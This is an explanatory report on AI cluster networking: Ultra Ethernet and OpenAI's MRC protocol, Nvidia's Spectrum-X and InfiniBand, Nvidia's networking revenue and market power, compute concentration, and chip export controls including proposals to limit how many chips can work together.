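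Ultra Ethernet therefore sprays packets over many paths. The sender puts a number called an entropy value into each packet, and switches include it in their hash, so a new number will probably send the packet along a different path. Two packets may still collide, but the next two probably will not, so a collision lasts for microseconds instead of the whole transfer. The switches need only standard hashing and the ability to mark packets when queues build up.

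InfiniBand's queue pairs take up memory for every partner a program communicates with, which becomes a burden when there are millions of them. Ultra Ethernet uses temporary connections instead. The first packet carries everything the receiver needs to set up a connection, so the sender can start at full speed without waiting for a reply. Either side can ask to close the connection when it is idle, and both then free the memory.

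Lost packets also slow transfers less. The receiver returns a 64-bit map showing which packets have arrived, and the sender resends only the missing ones. Switches may also trim a packet when their buffers are full, discarding the data but forwarding the header, so the receiver can request the packet again at once instead of waiting for a timeout. The network can therefore run without PFC.

A program can still request ordered delivery, which some scientific software requires, but its packets then follow a single path. Most AI traffic does not require ordered delivery. By Nvidia's measurements, over 97 percent of the traffic in its customers' clusters can arrive in any order.

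The criticism of InfiniBand applies best to the original standard and to ordinary RoCE, since Nvidia's recent InfiniBand has adaptive routing. Khashab and colleagues at Nvidia object to Ultra Ethernet's approach. They argue that a sender detects congestion only after several round trips, while a switch can detect it immediately, and that Ultra Ethernet usually controls the speed of all paths together. They prefer a lossless network because an adapter can't easily distinguish a lost packet from a late one. They report no runaway spread of PFC pauses in more than two years of operation.

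Ultra Ethernet sets one overall speed for each pair of endpoints, but a sender can also track which entropy values lead to congested paths and avoid them. The specification leaves that choice to each manufacturer, so two Ultra Ethernet adapters may perform quite differently.

### OpenAI's multipath protocol

OpenAI adopted many of these ideas without the full standard. On 5 May 2026 it released Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol that anyone may use. It had developed MRC with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) announced the release through the Open Compute Project, which publishes open designs for data centre equipment.

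MRC keeps RoCE's programming interface, adds packet spraying, selective retransmission and trimming, and turns PFC off. The sending adapter chooses the entire route by listing in each packet the switches it should pass through, and the switches follow fixed tables. If a packet is lost, the adapter stops using that path within tens of microseconds and sends probes to check whether it still works. OpenAI and Microsoft disabled the switches' own rerouting because it interfered with the adapters' load balancing.

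The protocol runs on adapters from Nvidia (ConnectX-8), AMD (Pollara and Vulcano) and Broadcom (Thor Ultra), and on switches with Nvidia or Broadcom chips. Microsoft's Fairwater site and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, use it, according to Converge Digest.

Araujo and colleagues report how MRC handled failures in production. During a job on 75,000 GPUs, a spine switch stopped forwarding packets. Throughput dipped and soon recovered, and the switch's later reboot had no effect. In a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty transceiver repeatedly cut four links between servers and a leaf switch. Throughput fell by about 25 percent for a minute, but the job kept running and no server had to leave it. MRC can't maintain a connection if the adapter's own transceiver fails, because all the adapter's ports then go down together.

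These findings come from the network's users, though its suppliers helped write them up. OpenAI and Microsoft had no large cluster on which to compare MRC with ordinary RoCE, so the production results show how well MRC handles faults but not how much it speeds up training.

Nvidia's engineers worked on MRC, but the company's Spectrum-X paper from the same month criticises a very similar design. When the sender's label set both the plane and the path, as in MRC, four simultaneous all-to-all exchanges on 32 servers ran at 55 to 80 GB per second, compared with about 92 for Spectrum-X. Nvidia ran this test itself, without NVLink, so most customers would see a smaller difference. OpenAI and Microsoft agree that one damaged plane could slow all the others, but they have not seen this in production. MRC recovers more slowly from a failed adapter port, typically taking a few seconds in a large job,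 compared with 3 milliseconds for Spectrum-X in Nvidia's small test.

The full Ultra Ethernet standard has spread more slowly. AMD and Broadcom advertise Pollara and Thor Ultra as Ultra Ethernet adapters, but the very large clusters that OpenAI and Microsoft describe run MRC. Martinelli and colleagues plan full compatibility only for the next generation of their European network. Kerner (2026) reports in *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* that version 1.1, released on 12 October 2026, extends the standard to scale-up networks and lets switches add up data as SHARP does.

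### Evidence from working clusters

Direct comparisons of InfiniBand and Ethernet are rare because few companies build the same large cluster twice. Meta came close with two clusters announced in March 2024, each with 24,576 H100 GPUs and 400-gigabit ports. One used RoCE, with switches from Arista and others that Meta designed itself, and the other used Nvidia's Quantum-2 InfiniBand. Meta tuned both until they performed equally well on large training jobs, and it trained the largest Llama 3 model on the RoCE cluster. This is good evidence that ordinary RoCE could match InfiniBand at that scale, at least for a company with Meta's engineers.

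The best-known Spectrum-X cluster is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which began with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. In October 2024 Nvidia said that the cluster's network sustained 95 percent of its maximum throughput, and that standard Ethernet would deliver only 60 percent. The 60 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Meta's experience, and Nvidia did not describe the network it was based on.

Khashab and colleagues point instead to xAI bringing Colossus to full capacity in four months. New clusters always contain some bad cables, for example because of dust in the connectors, and a network that can work around them can start training sooner. In Nvidia's tests, removing 10 percent of the links between switches cut Spectrum-X's bandwidth by 11 percent, close to the unavoidable loss. But many other things affect how quickly a company can build a data centre, so we can't tell from Colossus how much time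 the network saved.

SAKURAONE, a Japanese cluster with 800 H100 GPUs, uses a more open network. The 24 switches in its GPU network use Broadcom chips and run SONiC, an open-source operating system that works on switches from many manufacturers. According to *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026), the operator wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. The cluster ranked 49th in the June 2025 Top500 list and was the only system in the top 100 with a fully open networking stack.

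On the list's main benchmark, each GPU achieved 78 percent of the best speed a single GPU reached on matrix multiplication. That is a respectable result for RoCE, but the operator did not compare it with InfiniBand on the same servers. The cluster still uses Nvidia networking hardware, since all its adapters are ConnectX-7 cards.

Measurements from other systems suggest that the design of a network matters more than whether it is InfiniBand or Ethernet. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) collects results from several earlier studies. On Oracle's RoCE cloud network, bandwidth fell from 98 to 2 gigabits per second in the worst case. On the InfiniBand supercomputer Leonardo, it fell from 395 to 210. Two supercomputers with Slingshot, HPE's Ethernet-based network, showed no drop. The systems differ in age and in how many customers share them,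 so the comparison is rough.

In their own study, from October 2026, Bonato and colleagues examined how much network performance is needed for training. They recorded every exchange between GPUs in real jobs, along with the computation in between, and then calculated how long each job would take with a different network. In their model, a message takes a fixed delay plus a time proportional to its size, and no operation can start before the ones it depends on have finished. At 4,096 GPUs, the model's estimate was within 10 percent of the measured time.

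The answer depended heavily on the job:

- **Llama 70B, 128 GPUs.** Going from 100 to 200 gigabits per second roughly halved the time for a training step. Going from 800 to 1,600 nearly doubled the cost of the network and saved little time.
- **Grok-1, 4,096 GPUs.** Bandwidth made almost no difference, because computation took up most of the time.

For both, latency had a negligible effect between 1 and 50 microseconds, the range of current data centre networks. Low latency, InfiniBand's main advantage in 2019, would therefore hardly matter for these jobs. At 1 millisecond, which might occur between distant data centres, the Grok-1 step took about 31 seconds instead of 11.

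The model leaves out congestion and lost packets, so it gives the shortest time the job could take. It also assumes a fixed GPU speed. Faster GPUs would spend less time computing, and a job like Grok-1 might then need more bandwidth.

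## Revenue, market power and compute concentration (2020 to December 2026)

Nvidia's networking business now brings in about as much revenue in a week as Mellanox did in all of 2019. That includes revenue from NVLink, which Nvidia counts as networking but which did not come from Mellanox.

### Networking revenue

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 runs from late January 2026 to January 2027.

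| Period | Ended | Networking revenue | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | January 2021 | Under $3.1 billion | – |
| Fiscal 2023 | January 2023 | $3.7 billion | 25% |
| Fiscal 2024 | January 2024 | $8.6 billion | 18% |
| Fiscal 2025 | January 2025 | $13.0 billion | 11% |
| Fiscal 2026 | January 2026 | $31.4 billion | 16% |
| First quarter of fiscal 2027 | April 2026 | $14.8 billion | 20% |
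| Second quarter of fiscal 2027 | July 2026 | About $17.5 billion | 20% |

The figures for fiscal 2024 to 2026 come from Nvidia's annual report, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. The fiscal 2021 figure is an upper limit, because Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that networking revenue in fiscal 2026 was more than ten times as high as in fiscal 2021, according to CRN's *Nvidia Hits Record Quarterly Growth, Says It's The 'World's Largest Networking Business'*. For the latest quarter in the table, she gave only a growth rate of 18 percent, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion. If networking kept its 20 percent share, it brought in about $21 billion.

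Networking made up a larger share of data-centre revenue in fiscal 2023 than it does today. The share fell when GPU sales rose sharply, then partly recovered after Nvidia began selling racks in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs. Networking revenue in the four quarters of fiscal 2026 was about $5.0 billion, $7.3 billion, $8.2 billion and $11.0 billion. Kress attributed the third-quarter growth to NVLink, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. She attributed the fourth-quarter growth to NVLink, Ethernet and InfiniBand, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia Q4 shines, sees strong hyperscaler, enterprise demand*.

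Nvidia doesn't regularly break down its networking revenue by product, but Spectrum-X's share can be roughly estimated. In August 2025 Kress put Spectrum-X sales at more than $10 billion a year, or $2.5 billion a quarter. A year later she said they had grown 2.6-fold, which implies at least $6.5 billion a quarter, or 37 percent of all networking revenue. That excludes InfiniBand, whose revenue more than quadrupled in the year to April 2026. In late 2025 Nvidia's customers were connecting their GPUs to InfiniBand about as often as to Ethernet, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*. Products based on Mellanox technology may therefore bring in more than half of networking revenue, though the InfiniBand portion is uncertain.

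### Is Spectrum-X larger than all its rivals?

In May, on NVIDIA's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that Spectrum-X was "now larger than all Ethernet network peers combined". A month later, the market-research firm IDC published much lower figures in *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026). It put Nvidia's sales of data-centre Ethernet switches at $2.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 21.5 percent of a $10 billion market, compared with 20.7 percent for Arista and about 18 percent for Cisco.

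Part of the gap arises because IDC's figure covers only switches, while Spectrum-X also includes adapters, cables and software. But this difference cannot explain the whole gap. Other companies sold about $7.9 billion of data-centre Ethernet switches that quarter. To exceed that, Spectrum-X revenue would have had to be more than half of Nvidia's networking revenue, which also included NVLink and InfiniBand.

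Kress may have meant only Ethernet for AI clusters, a smaller market, but Nvidia did not lead that market in switches alone. The research firm Dell'Oro ranked it a close second in the second quarter of 2026, behind Celestica, a contract manufacturer that builds switches for large cloud companies. Kress did not define "peers". Her statement could be true if she left out manufacturers such as Celestica, or if she compared everything in Spectrum-X with rivals' sales to AI clusters alone. By switch revenue, the usual measure, Nvidia is one of several large suppliers.

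IDC's figures are not entirely consistent either. In June 2026, IDC reported that Nvidia led the data-centre segment for the first time, after growing 193 percent in a year. That growth implies sales of about $0.7 billion in early 2025, but IDC (2025) originally reported $1.46 billion for that quarter. IDC (2025) also ranked Nvidia first in the following quarter, with a 25.9 percent share. IDC probably revised its earlier data or changed what it counts, so its growth rate is less reliable than the rough size of Nvidia's share.

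These rankings also omit Broadcom, because it sells chips to switch makers rather than finished switches. Arista and Celestica both depend heavily on its chips, so a ranking of chip suppliers would look more concentrated than one of switch brands.

### How networking could reinforce the GPU business

Joint design is the best documented link between the two businesses. Nvidia can plan GPUs, adapters, switches and software together, years ahead, and test them as one system. IDC credits this approach for Nvidia's rise in Ethernet and says rivals cannot match it with separate network hardware. Joint design also raises Nvidia's revenue per customer. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue from a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $18 billion with the Hopper generation of GPUs, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which includes more of Nvidia's own processors and network parts.

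Nvidia also offers NVLink, as NVLink Fusion, to companies that design their own processors, so a cloud company could replace Nvidia's GPUs with its own chips and still buy Nvidia's network. Nvidia extended the programme with the chip designer MediaTek in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

Bundling would be more worrying for competitors. TechTime's *Israel-Built Ethernet Puts Nvidia at the Center of the AI Infrastructure Overhaul* argues that Spectrum-X stops large customers from "escaping" to other Ethernet suppliers when they don't want InfiniBand. But that describes an attractive product range and doesn't show that Nvidia forces anyone to buy its switches. Meta's RoCE cluster and SAKURAONE both connect Nvidia GPUs without Nvidia switches, so large buyers can buy the GPUs separately. A smaller buyer that wants a complete, tested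 system has less choice in practice.

Shortages give Nvidia another form of power because it decides which customers wait. In August 2026 Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to revenue doubling in fiscal 2028, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70 percent. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia later raised that forecast to 75 percent and that its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. By April Nvidia already had $145 billion in inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments, and few rivals could reserve that much manufacturing capacity.

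It is hard to establish whether Nvidia uses chip allocation to punish customers who also buy from competitors. Jonathan Ross, then head of the competing chip company Groq, told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that buyers feared delays if they did so. Nvidia says it allocates chips fairly. Ross had an interest in making the complaint, and his complaint concerned GPUs and similar chips, not networking.

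Nvidia also finances its customers. By August 2026 it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories. For smaller cloud companies, it guarantees to pay for part of a data centre's capacity, which helps them borrow, and takes a share of their rental revenue above a minimum. "We get paid twice," Kress said. In Portsmouth, Ohio, Nvidia secured 4.25 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for OpenAI on condition that the campus hosts only Nvidia computing. This is direct evidence of exclusivity, at least for GPUs, but it may not extend to every switch, since OpenAI designed its MRC protocol to run on Broadcom's chips as well as Nvidia's.

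### What competition authorities have found

The European Commission approved the Mellanox purchase without conditions in December 2019, after examining whether Nvidia could tie GPUs and network equipment together or make competitors' products work less well with its own. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia from buying the processor designer Arm. The FTC named DPUs as one of the markets where Nvidia could harm rivals, because BlueField and competing cards use Arm's designs. Nvidia abandoned the Arm deal in February 2022, so no court ruled on the argument.

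The conditions China set in April 2020 for the Mellanox purchase bar Nvidia from tying its GPUs to Mellanox equipment or treating customers who buy them separately worse on price, service or software. Nvidia must also supply China on fair terms and keep its products compatible with competitors' hardware. It may ask the regulator to lift the conditions after six years. The regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 and announced a preliminary finding on 15 September 2025 that Nvidia had violated the conditions and China's antimonopoly law. It gave no details and said it would investigate further. Nvidia said that it complied with the law. In November 2025 the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, but it did not name Nvidia. No final decision appears to have followed, so the status of the case is unclear. The preliminary finding is weak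 evidence of bundling because US export rules restricted some of the sales that the conditions required, and the investigation began during a trade dispute.

In 2024 Reuters reported that the European Commission was also asking customers whether they had to buy network equipment to get GPUs. France's competition authority warned the same year about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies and the industry's dependence on its CUDA software. Neither the inquiry nor the warning was a finding that Nvidia had broken the law.

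### Who controls the largest clusters

Compute concentration is the degree to which a few companies or states supply or control the computing power needed for the largest AI models. One argument is that Nvidia's networking has increased it. Few companies can build a network that joins 100,000 GPUs, and most of those companies buy at least the GPUs and adapters from Nvidia. Google offers cloud customers access to up to 960,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs across several sites, and Microsoft's Fairwater data centre has hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs. Even Amazon, which designs its own AI chips and network, ordered another 2 million Nvidia GPUs in August 2026.

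The best counterargument is that other companies already build networks of this size. Google connects its TPU chips with links and optical switches it designed, and trained its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023. In 2025, Amazon used its own network to connect nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Companies that prefer Nvidia's GPUs can use Broadcom's switch chips instead of Nvidia's, and MRC has shown that these can work at very large scale. Broadcom makes Nvidia less indispensable, but buyers still depend on a few chip suppliers.

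Huawei sells an alternative to Nvidia's systems, mainly for China. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend chips with optical links so that they work almost like one large server. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it had nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack but used about four times the electricity. Huawei made up for weaker chips by using more of them and a strong network. This approach is more attractive where electricity is plentiful than where a lack of it limits construction.

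Companies can also spread training over several sites. *ScaleAcross* (2026), by Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, gives reasons to do so: a single data centre has limits on power, cooling and density, and some data is not allowed to leave its country. They note that RoCE does not naturally extend over long distances. They emulated two data centres in software, so their work can test network designs but does not show that training on real GPUs would run efficiently.

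Planning makes a large difference in the earlier example. A signal needs about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre. If a ring of 1,024 GPUs runs through two sites that far apart, each of its 2,046 rounds waits for the long link, which adds about 10 seconds. But each site could add up its own gradients first and send the other site only the total. The 140 GB would then cross once in each direction, and a link of 10 terabits per second would add about 0.12 seconds, including the signal delay, to 3.3 seconds of computing.

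Engineers can reduce the traffic further by letting each site train separately for a while. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, matched ordinary training in a test where eight groups of processors communicated about 500 times less. Later work found that results get worse as the number of groups rises.

Multi-site training makes it easier to find enough power and land, but each site still needs a fast internal network. Nvidia also sells equipment for the long links between sites, under the name Spectrum-XGS. Multi-site training therefore weakens the advantage of owning one enormous site more than it weakens Nvidia's position.

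Ownership of AI clusters can also become less concentrated while one supplier dominates. Nvidia has an interest in having many customers, and its complete systems have made ownership less concentrated by letting companies and governments without networking expertise build large clusters. In the quarter to July 2026, the largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $49 billion of its data-centre revenue, and all other customers for $40 billion. Smaller AI cloud companies expected to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from 3 a year earlier.

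However, the companies that own the machines are not always the ones that use them. Large cloud companies and AI laboratories rent capacity from smaller cloud companies. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments alone come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. It is also hard to tell from Nvidia's sales figures who ends up owning the machines. Two direct customers provided 22 and 14 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2026, but direct customers can be manufacturers that build servers for others.

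Networking probably explains only a small part of why so few organisations control the largest clusters. The network is a small part of a cluster's cost, and buyers can get one from several suppliers. Money, electricity and GPUs are harder to obtain. Nvidia's networking has a stronger effect on concentration among chip suppliers, since a company that competes with Nvidia's GPUs must now also offer a good way to connect tens of thousands of chips.

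### Interconnect in export rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China partly by how fast they could communicate. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

- it could exchange at least 600 GB per second with other chips, counting both directions;
- it had a computing score of at least 4,800, which is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand.

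Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992. Its NVLink connections ran at exactly 600 GB per second.

A chip could avoid the rule by falling below either limit, so Nvidia kept the computing power and slowed the links. It sold China the A800 and then the H800, both with NVLink at 400 GB per second. This made training less convenient but had little effect on the scale-out network, so companies could still build large clusters, as DeepSeek did with the H800.

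In October 2023 the department dropped the bandwidth test. Chips now needed a licence if they scored 4,800 or more, or if they scored lower but packed a lot of computing power into a small area. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had only about 15 percent of the H100's computing score but kept the full 900 GB per second of NVLink bandwidth. Its fast links and memory made it useful for running models, especially large ones that need several GPUs.

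The US government restricted chips by bandwidth again in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. It later loosened its policy, and under a January 2026 rule officials consider applications case by case for chips with a computing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 qualifies, and it can keep full-speed NVLink because the new limits do not cover interconnect bandwidth.

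Even so, China has bought few of these chips from Nvidia. In May 2026, Kress said that the US had approved H200 licences but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would allow imports. In the following quarter, H200 sales to China were less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion.

### Proposals to limit how many chips can work together

A limit on bandwidth applies to every chip, including those in small systems. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described a "fixed set" design that would limit the size of the cluster instead. Each chip would communicate at full speed with a predetermined group of others, identified by cryptographic keys, and slowly with anything else. An exporter could then sell chips for modest uses with less risk that the buyer would combine thousands of them to train a leading model.

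The size of the effect depends on the limit. Suppose each group is one eight-GPU server from the earlier example, and each GPU can send only 1 GB per second to other servers. The 35 GB exchange then takes 35 seconds instead of 0.7. This lengthens a training step from 4 seconds to about 38, so adding more servers would help little.

But training methods that communicate less could undo much of this. If the servers synchronised only once every 500 steps, as in DiLoCo, the same slow exchange would add an average of 0.07 seconds per step. The limit would still hinder training somewhat, because a 70-billion-parameter model would need groups of more than eight GPUs, and splitting training across 128 or so separate groups might produce a worse model. The limit would need to become stricter as such methods improved.

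Stricter limits would also interfere with more legitimate work. Running a large mixture-of-experts model for many users can take dozens or hundreds of closely connected GPUs, and a group that large may also be useful for training. The restriction would have to cover every path out of the chip, including PCIe, or a buyer could send data through the server's main processor and an ordinary network card. The buyer also has the hardware and plenty of time to tamper with it.

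Trust is a further obstacle. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or remote switches. It also argued publicly that building such controls into chips would create weaknesses attackers could exploit. Part of this criticism does not apply to a fixed group, which would not require remote access. But foreign buyers would still have to accept a restriction requested by another government, while Huawei could offer them chips without one.
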